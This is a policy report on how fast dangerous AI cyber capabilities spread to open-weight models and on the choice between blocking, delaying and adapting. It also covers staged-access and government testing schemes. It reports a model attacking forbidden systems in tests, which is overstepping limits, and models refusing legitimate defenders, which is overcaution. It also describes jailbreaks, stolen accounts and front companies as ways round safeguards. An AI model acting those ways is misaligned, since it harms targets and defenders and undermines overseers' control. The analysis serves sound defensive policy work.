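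Attacking a real target costs more than attacking a simulated one. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each. That is over 20 times the price of a GLM-5.2 run on AISI's simulated network, but a small criminal group could still afford it.

Open models lag closed ones in general ability as well as in hacking. Epoch's average lag for 2026 is four months (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*), up from the three months it found in October 2025. AISI, by contrast, found that the lag in hacking had shrunk.

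*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extrapolates the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and finds that the gap would close on that date, but Dborin didn't believe this result. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate tests, the average lag was flat at just under five months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December with a different index from the same company. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model scored 368. Raschka also measured the lag on the day each model's weights came out. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. These lags show no steady trend.

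A forecast based on task length deserves the same suspicion as Dborin's line. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and an advocate of open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The estimate used data from METR, a nonprofit that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time. Mozilla calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. They would also have to do it without closed models to copy from, because a model can't be distilled before it exists.

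### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different abilities. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier overall could easily be consistent with AISI's estimate that it was five months behind on short hacking tasks.

Developers also train their models to do well on popular tests. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI checked this with a private test that Z.ai could not have trained on, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 to Opus 4.8's 60.7, and was well behind even the older Opus 4.6. On a public set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 and Opus 4.8 scored 97.1. A planner using only the mathematics scores would find no lag, because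 both models were near the top of the scale.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, makes the related point that one fixed set of tests gives a misleading history of the lag, because old tests become too easy to separate the best models and the newest are too hard to measure earlier ones well.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A government that learns of a capability before its release gets more time than the published lag.

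Estimates differ most on how fast prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) cites earlier work which found that the price per token, at a given level of performance, falls by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. The paper instead calculates the cost of running a whole test by multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. Among models with similar scores, it estimates that this cost fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and late 2025.

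Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to studying a later period, including far more models, and counting the cost of whole tests. The last matters because newer models write far more before they answer. If the price of a token falls tenfold but the model uses five times as many, the price of the task only halves. Attackers pay for finished tasks, so the estimates by task are the better guide, though they vary a lot. On a test of graduate-level science, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year among the best models and only 1.7 among the weakest. On software engineering, Gundlach and colleagues had too little data to be sure that prices fell at all.

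The study also found that the cost of running the tests stayed flat or rose over the period, because people kept moving to bigger models that reason for longer. The newest capability can therefore remain expensive while last year's gets very cheap. A government estimating how long a particular capability will stay scarce should track the price of that capability rather than the price of the newest models.

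Most of these lags assume that the user can run the largest models. Mozilla's suggested set-up for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more specialised chips, though the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, say that eight Nvidia GB300s are enough. The best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below. Someone limited to one graphics card or one server therefore waits longer than four months, unless they rent enough chips to run the largest models.

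### Planning with a range

AISI's newest simulated network, Zero Energy, has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its builders planted no route for an attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The typical cost of a success fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about eleven weeks later. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a fault in its set-up gave the models a better start than intended.

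OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. If an open-weight model follows it by four to seven months, that model will arrive between January and April 2027. Using Barry's figure of six to seven months, it would arrive in March or April. The ability to carry out the hardest attacks could take longer to spread, as it did with Kimi K3, but a thief who stole the weights could have it immediately.

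A government doesn't always need to narrow the January-to-April range. A town council that can update its software in six weeks should aim to finish by January, since it gains nothing by waiting. If replacing old industrial equipment takes two years, the work should have started before the capability existed, and the council needs temporary protection now, whichever date is right. The exact date matters most for work that takes about four to seven months. For that work, the government should plan for January unless hurrying is very expensive, and test each major open-weight model as soon as it appears.

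Biology is harder to plan for because AISI measured only cyber abilities and warns against applying its measurements to others. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. Without a measured lag for biology, planners have only the formula, which gives a much wider range, and a single published model would make the capability available to everyone.

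## Choosing between blocking spread, delaying it and adapting to it

A government that expects an open-weight model with a dangerous ability in a few months can try to prevent it, delay it, or prepare for it. Nearly every proposal combines these approaches, and people who argue bitterly about them often want similar things for the next year or two. They disagree more about what a policy should aim for after that.

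### Keeping a capability out of reach

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for blocking spread. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper mainly argues that rival states can deter each other from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Its chapter on nonproliferation deals with terrorists and small hostile states, which they think are too unpredictable to rely on deterring.

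Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. If it helps defenders more, it should spread freely. If it helps attackers more and the harm could be catastrophic, governments should limit it. They put biology and critical infrastructure in this second group. An engineered virus would spread while scientists were still looking for a treatment, and many natural viruses still have no cure. Power and water companies often run old software that they cannot take offline to repair, or whose maker has gone out of business. The Chrome browser is much easier to defend because it gets frequent updates.

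One of the three proposed controls is compute security, which means knowing where every advanced AI chip is, as governments try to do with enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, buyers would report any resale, and inspectors would check that buyers still had the chips. Chips could also report their own location and switch off if someone smuggled them abroad.

Information security means guarding model weights and important research against terrorists, and against employees who might publish the weights out of conviction. Hendrycks and colleagues think keeping out a superpower's spies is implausible, since it could take years and would drive away many foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They also want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

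The remaining pillar, called AI security, covers safeguards on models that the public can use, including identity checks that would give a verified virologist more access than an anonymous user. Governments would test the safeguards, and a developer would be presumed partly responsible if its model helped someone cause great harm.

Safeguards do little once a model's weights are public, and protecting one company's weights does not help if another company publishes an equally capable model. When many developers can build such a model, the plan therefore depends heavily on the agreement about publication. Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals could make such an agreement out of self-interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear, biological and chemical arms. But it would have to cover every country with a developer able to match the model, and the number of such developers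 grows as costs fall.

### Why AI is harder to contain than uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues support the comparison of AI chips to uranium by citing a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. If computing power determines what a model can do, controlling chips limits what terrorists can build.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts the danger but thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. She asks readers to imagine that a small nuclear weapon needed less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. At first inspectors could watch the large stocks and the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would intrude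 on more people over time and become less effective.

Her point is compatible with the 95% figure, because the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling. A chip rule that covers everyone able to build a dangerous model today will miss some of the people able to build one next year. Toner adds that a task that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

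Detection is harder too. Uranium enrichment plants are large and handle detectable material, whereas anyone can copy a file of weights instantly, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out. Training a frontier model still takes a huge data centre, which satellites can spot, so Toner thinks chip export controls can realistically limit how many players train the very best models, but she thinks they are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

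Nuclear nonproliferation was expensive even with these advantages. It took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

### How the enforcement burden grows

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, puts the problem in economic terms. Each actor compares what a capability is worth to it with the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth having, even if no government relaxes its rules. A control regime tolerates access by only some of these actors and has to hold back the rest. The enforcement burden grows as the gap widens between demand and tolerated access, and may eventually exceed what the regime can sustain.

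An invented example shows how quickly that can happen. Suppose a capability costs $100 million at first, two untrusted groups would pay that much, and each tenfold fall in cost multiplies the number of such groups by ten. Watching each group costs $1 million a year, and the agency watching them has $50 million a year to spend. If the capability's cost falls fourfold a year, the rate Fist gave Congress, 50 groups will be willing to pay for it after 2.3 years, and watching them will take the agency's whole budget.

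Halving the cost of watching each group would give the agency six more months, and tripling the cost of the capability would give it nine and a half. The agency would gain much more time from a method whose cost rises only tenfold when the number of groups rises a hundredfold, such as checking orders at a few chip sellers instead of following every buyer. If covering one group still cost $1 million, the $50 million would then cover 2,500 groups and last more than five years. Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises.

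He finds that a regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. A government that reliably prevented even one could keep its regime going. He still expects export controls and similar tools to delay the spread of a capability rather than contain it permanently, and he wants governments to use the delay to prepare defences. He thinks these are best built around the other things an attacker needs, because those may stay scarce after the models become widely available.

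Raising the cost also deters mainly those actors for whom the capability was barely worth the original cost. A foreign intelligence service that values a hacking tool at $500 million will pay $30 million for it as readily as $10 million.

American officials ran into the practical difficulties of blocking spread in the summer of 2026. In June, they ordered Anthropic to cut off its newest Mythos and Fable models for every user outside the United States, according to *Don't bet on an AI trickle-down*, an opinion column in The Indian Express. Anthropic complied by suspending access for everyone, and the government lifted the restrictions from 1 July. Officials then went back to letting companies decide which customers to trust.

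That approach also had gaps. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists the three parent companies as likely to have ties to the Chinese military. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* explains that the sales were legal because American export rules on AI did not cover such subsidiaries.

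A control can speed up the spread it is meant to slow. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how users choose between channels that a government can monitor and channels that it cannot. Changing the relative costs may steer users towards the monitored channels, make little difference, or push them towards the unmonitored ones. The Indian Express column describes something like the last case, arguing that Chinese open-weight models become more attractive to India as the best American ones become harder to access.

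### How many months a control buys

The formula for the wait until a group with budget B can afford a capability that first cost C was t = ln(C/B) / ln(r), where r is the factor by which the cost falls each year. If a control multiplies the cost by k, the wait becomes ln(kC/B) / ln(r). The difference between the two, in years, is:

extra time = ln(k) / ln(r)

C and B drop out, so errors in estimating them don't matter here. The control delays every group that could not yet afford the capability by the same amount of time, but it does not delay a group that can already pay the higher cost.

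| Yearly fall in cost (r) | Time bought by tripling the cost | Time bought by raising it tenfold | Increase needed to buy two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 25 months | 9 times |
| 6 | 7 months | 15 months | 36 times |
| 16 | 5 months | 10 months | 256 times |
| 60 | 3 months | 7 months | 3,600 times |

It is hard to imagine a chip control that would make training 36 times as expensive for everyone, let alone 3,600 times. Such an increase would also delay spread only once. To keep a capability scarce permanently, a government would have to keep tightening its controls, multiplying the cost by r again every year.

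A control must also restrain developers who would otherwise publish their models' weights. Tripling a criminal group's costs achieves little if a foreign company can still develop a model at the old cost and post the weights online.

The lag of Chinese developers offers a rough check on these numbers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Cutting them off completely would therefore add about seven months, the same delay as tripling the cost at r = 6. But following includes reading published research and picking up ideas from conversations, as well as distillation and theft. No government could stop all of that, so seven months is roughly an upper limit.

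The US lead in computing power has delayed China less than the formula would predict. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also puts the lag at six and a half months, although the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power. If that made training 16 times as expensive for Chinese developers, the formula would give a lag of about 19 months at r = 6. The comparison is crude, since no single company has all of a country's chips, but copying and imitation probably explain part of the difference.

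### Buying time and using it

Because a given AI capability gets cheaper so quickly, Toner wants governments to concentrate on what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when people can clearly see a dangerous capability coming and when it becomes widely available. In that time, governments and companies can fix software, improve disease monitoring and plan how to recover from an attack.

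Limited controls give a country more time to adapt by delaying the spread of AI capabilities, and Toner considers the current practice of keeping the newest models private useful. Holding new models back for longer may also help. ChinaTalk supposes that following American developers saves Chinese developers about six months. If so, waiting another six months before release would deprive them of roughly six months of new models to learn from.

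Better forecasting lets a country start adapting earlier. Toner praises the AI companies that have begun uplift trials for biological weapons. When costs fall fast, forecasting looks like better value than restriction. Learning of a capability six months sooner adds six months to prepare, however fast costs fall. To gain the same six months, a control would have to make the capability about 2.4 times as expensive if costs fall sixfold a year (r = 6), and nearly eight times as expensive if they fall 60-fold (r = 60).

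Forecasts can be wrong in either direction, however. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did better at hacking than AISI's trends predicted. In biology, forecasts may have overestimated the models. Toner judged that the buffer had already started for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were close to giving such help. But the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from mid-2025, found no detectable benefit on its main measure. If this was a false alarm, it does limited damage, because better vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment are useful even without an AI threat.

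Toner doubts that the buffer will be enough if progress is so fast that several new threats, economic disruption and a geopolitical crisis all arrive within a few years. Even a single threat could leave too little time to adapt, or require changes that utilities and hospitals find too hard to make. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. That would leave almost no buffer, because the models would have spread before anyone knew what they could do.

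Toner and Hendrycks disagree less than the title of her essay suggests. She reads his paper as calling for indefinite nonproliferation, but it says that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and gives policymakers time to build resilience. Toner has also found in conversation that many advocates of nonproliferation want only a delay of a year or two, partly because they fear losing control of AI itself. She limits her own argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI that escapes human control.

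The choice still affects what a government builds now. A government that expects a control to last a year can write an end date into the law, while one that expects to need the control forever has to keep widening its powers to inspect and forbid.

### Resilience first

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give adaptation the most weight. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They use three marks to judge how extraordinary an intervention is:

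- It restricts activity because of harms that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated them.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product someone else misuses.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

The more of these three features an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. The June order to Anthropic seems to have had all of them. A law requiring a licence for every new model would have the first two, but it would not bypass normal government if a legislature debated and passed it. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip export controls a modest intervention and accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time.

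They support their case with earlier technologies such as encryption. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed mandatory access to encrypted data for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping. This shows that officials can badly misjudge a technology's benefits. It is weaker evidence about dangerous AI, because encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that can write cyberattacks is useful to both attackers and defenders.

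Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to find the ones that break it, are a closer comparison. For years they have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, but defenders used them heavily and had the advantage of knowing their own systems, so software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were painful, when 15-year-olds took down major shopping sites.

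The fuzzing precedent applies best to software whose owners repair it quickly. Fuzzers find flaws, but turning a flaw into an attack usually took a skilled person. Models such as Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 can now do much of that work. A browser maker can use the same models to repair flaws first, but a water company can't do so if nobody maintains its software. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and they want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing of their systems.

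Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that some threats have no adequate defence. They cite the American attempt during the Cold War to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which failed despite heavy spending. For biological threats, Kapoor and Narayanan would add checks when people buy materials and equipment, so that the defence does not depend on having a cure. These checks help a great deal if suppliers everywhere carry them out, but much less if a few do not.

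They also argue that relying on restriction does more harm when it eventually fails. One discovery that made training much cheaper could make a capability available to everyone, and a country that had neglected its defences would then suffer more. They say that resilience is far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation, though they don't estimate the cost of either. But resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, at which they think the American government performs badly.

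### Whom restriction delays

Restricting a model delays defenders as well as attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares how soon each group could find a substitute. In his baseline, he assumes that well-resourced attackers need about 1.05 years on average, because they can steal or copy a model, or buy access to one, while ordinary defenders need 1.43 years.

Under those assumptions, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after one year of restriction. Publishing the weights at the start would raise access to 100% for both groups, so the defenders would gain more. But access would also rise from almost nothing to 100% among people with few resources and no other route to the capability, and some of them would misuse it. Commey therefore does not conclude that publishing is better. Each of the four release policies he compared came out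 best under some assumptions, and the results depended heavily on the ranges he chose.

Restriction also gives power to whoever controls access. The Indian Express column warns that the best AI is becoming a privilege that Washington can grant or withdraw at will, and notes that American officials had spoken of reserving frontier models for "trusted partners". Kapoor and Narayanan worry about the same power at home, where a licensing office could end up deciding what citizens may publish and research. They ask anyone who favours restrictions to say in advance where they would stop, including whether they would ban open weights, require approval for each new model or limit where researchers may travel.

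### When each choice is better

Blocking makes most sense when a successful attack would be catastrophic, no defence could be ready in time, and few developers can reach the capability. The governments with power over those developers must also agree to enforce the block. The best candidate is a model that could stand in for the rare experts needed to create a new pathogen. OpenAI and Anthropic both judge that their current models fall short of this. Even for such a model, a government should check every year whether anyone outside the agreement can now afford to train one.

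Delay is better when a specific defence is under way and will be finished soon. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to replace vulnerable software. If forecasts give three months' warning before a closed model gains the capability, and open models follow five months later, the hospitals have eight months and are four short. A control that triples the cost for developers who might publish such a model would add seven months at r = 6, which is enough, but only three at r = 60, which would leave the work a month late. The control is hard to justify if nobody can name the work that the extra months would allow.

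Adaptation should come first when the weights are already public, as they are for GLM-5.3, or when the defence will take much longer to prepare than the delay any control could achieve. It also suits cases where defenders can use the model better than attackers can, as browser makers did with fuzzers. A government that cannot tell how fast costs are falling can still start on long projects such as replacing old industrial equipment, because they will be needed however fast costs fall.

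## Testing models before release and opening access in stages

Defenders can make better use of the adaptation buffer if they get a new model before everyone else does, and a developer can arrange this while its model stays closed. The usual sequence has five steps:

1. The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, and so does a government body.
2. The developer decides which functions to give the public and which to keep for approved users, normally by putting stricter or looser safeguards on the same model.
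3. People who want the restricted functions prove who they are and explain what they need them for.
4. The developer monitors approved users, because a criminal can steal an honest user's account.
5. The developer widens access once its safeguards are good enough, or once a similar model is so easy to get that holding back protects nobody.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, the US government's AI tester, agreed in May 2026 with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Early tests can miss abilities that appear in later versions of a model. AISI found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack twice as often as an earlier one. Testing just before release catches more, but leaves the developer little time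 to fix problems.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). After that they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times what Anthropic now charges for Fable 5.2.

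In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. The main criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), is that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

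The first partners quickly found serious flaws, more than 10,000 by 22 May, according to the initial update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier release with Claude Opus 4.6.

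By October the count had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws, which partners had found between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because only 33 organisations supplied figures. Anthropic sells the model, so the totals deserve some caution. The best check on them is a separate scan of open-source software, where security firms reviewed most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated serious. About 91% of those reviewed were real, but only 62% were serious, so the model often overstated severity.

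Repairs went much more slowly. By late May, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down its reporting. By October, software makers had released just over 9,300 patches, enough for about 7% of the known flaws if each patch fixed one. Some of the remaining flaws may be minor or have patches awaiting release. But by then the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks too. Glasswing gave defenders a head start of about five months, and they seem to have spent much of it finding flaws faster than they could repair them.

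Anthropic also had to decide when to let the public use such a model. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. A week later it launched Claude Fable 5 with deliberately conservative safeguards that could also block some legitimate security work, its product manager Dianne Penn told Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Anthropic had apparently chosen to block most hacking requests instead of waiting for safeguards that could tell attackers from defenders. It set the condition for release and also judged when it had met that condition, a judgement that a government might reasonably want an outside tester to make.

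### From invitations to applications

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need the most advanced cyber tools, too many to choose by hand. On 6 October it merged Glasswing into a programme that security professionals apply to join. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, and the company's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the rules for each.

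| Level | Main work allowed | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems to find their weaknesses | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | The same for power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | None |

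An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A security-testing firm applying for Red Team access needs outside proof of its work, such as accreditation. A smaller firm without accreditation can qualify if it has existed for a year, employs two certified testers, and supplies a recent report, contract or client reference. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance.

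Anthropic then keeps records of what approved users do and looks for misuse. It exempts some customers who already had permission to use its strongest models without leaving records, which weakens monitoring of the models that need it most. Firms that want to use the programme for clients need separate approval, and their clients may not instruct the model directly.

*Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested these levels by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage cyberattack challenges, with five attempts at each. The public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense access, four attempts succeeded and the safeguards blocked the other 46 at some point. With Red Team access, the safeguards blocked none and the model completed 34. Anthropic still blocks some destructive actions at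 that level, such as deploying ransomware, but protection against most attacks there depends on having approved the right people.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra to the public but limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government, organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and companies that OpenAI already trusted with its cyber tools. OpenAI declined to name them.

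OpenAI planned to extend access next through Daybreak Blue, the lower level of its programme for defenders. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, members can look for flaws, review code and analyse malicious software, and the higher level, Daybreak Red, also allows offensive work. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. The last criterion favours people who maintain widely used software but leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion.

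For everyone else, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got past the model, OpenAI adds filters outside it and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

There is much less public evidence of what defenders achieved with Astra than with Mythos Preview. Cloudflare and Mozilla can confirm or dispute the results Anthropic published, but outsiders do not know whom to ask about Astra. OpenAI has reported more about GPT-5.6-Cyber, an earlier model for approved users. The model found a serious flaw in Chrome, which Google fixed, and more than 400 flaws in the core of a well-known operating system, according to SecurityBrief Asia. A government that helps pay for such a programme should ask for results from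 named participants and let them withhold the details until the flaws are fixed.

### The White House testing framework

President Trump ordered officials in June 2026 to agree a testing framework with AI developers. They finished it by early August but have not published it. The nearest primary text is his order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for developers to do three things:

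- ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

These provisions are voluntary for companies, and the order rules out using them to require a licence or approval for new models. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that taking part may still be close to compulsory in practice, since a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds.

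The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking might therefore fall outside it.

People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither term clearly. During the review, companies keep the model in a high-security environment and record who uses it. Officials asked for versions as close as possible to the ones going on sale.

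The framework leaves out open-weight models, so it does not cover GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon's Ergo. The US government has little influence over the two Chinese developers, but it could ask Amazon to take part. Testing before release is arguably more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot correct mistakes after releasing the weights.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects that large companies have read the rules while most open-source developers have not. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups argue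 that Congress needs the framework's text while it considers its own rules.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models on them. That reason does not apply to the rules on who should submit a model and when, which are also secret.

The government's own testers are also short of money. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At the time, the U.S. center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

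### Outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review compliance. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

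In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore start before they have a standard to audit against. Each company also chooses its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. An auditor could still usefully review staged access by sampling applications and checking whether the company examined the evidence and investigated suspicious activity.

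### Who decides, and who is left out

A company can approve users quickly and knows how they use its model, but it also wants customers. Fortune reported that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and a security firm that got access gained an advantage over competitors that did not.

Governments can check applicants against criminal and intelligence records, but they can also use access to reward friends and punish critics. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the administration could use a role in choosing partners against companies it is in conflict with. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes one such conflict that already existed, in which the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain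 risk and Anthropic had sued.

Anthropic's present arrangement is a sensible compromise, since the company decides on ordinary applications and involves the US government only for the most dangerous work. But a power company in Brazil or Kenya needs a review involving the US government to get the fullest access for testing its own grid. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner under the White House framework. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run work like Glasswing. Such a body could include other countries, though it would need access to the intelligence records that make government checks useful.

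A small organisation such as a town hospital may qualify for Defense access but have nobody to use it. Free credits, such as the $35 million fund for open-source developers described in ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), help skilled volunteers more than they help the hospital. Trump's order directs officials to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

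Some legitimate researchers also get turned away. Individuals cannot apply for Red Team access, however good their record, and neither can new firms without an accreditation or published findings. By August, frontier models had frequently refused requests from many defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI admits that Astra's checks may sometimes stop work with no obvious connection to security. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Appeals to someone outside the company would be fairer, and would show whether the rules keep rejecting the same kinds of people.

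### How staged access fails

An attacker may get in with a false identity, a front company or a stolen account. AI companies already deal with large numbers of fake accounts that people open to copy their models. The attacker is hard to spot because searching code for flaws is also what defenders do, so the target is usually a better clue than the request. Warning signs include:

- work on systems that the user does not own or have permission to test;
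- logins from unexpected places, or a sudden rise in use;
- near-identical requests from companies that claim no connection.

The developer can see the first sign only if it asks for a list of authorised targets in advance. It can limit the damage by capping the number of users and making passwords expire, as Anthropic does. Checking users does not help when the model goes beyond its task. In tests based on the break-in at Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack forbidden systems 56% of the time. Astra never did, but a developer that loosens safeguards for trusted users still needs to monitor the model as well as the user.

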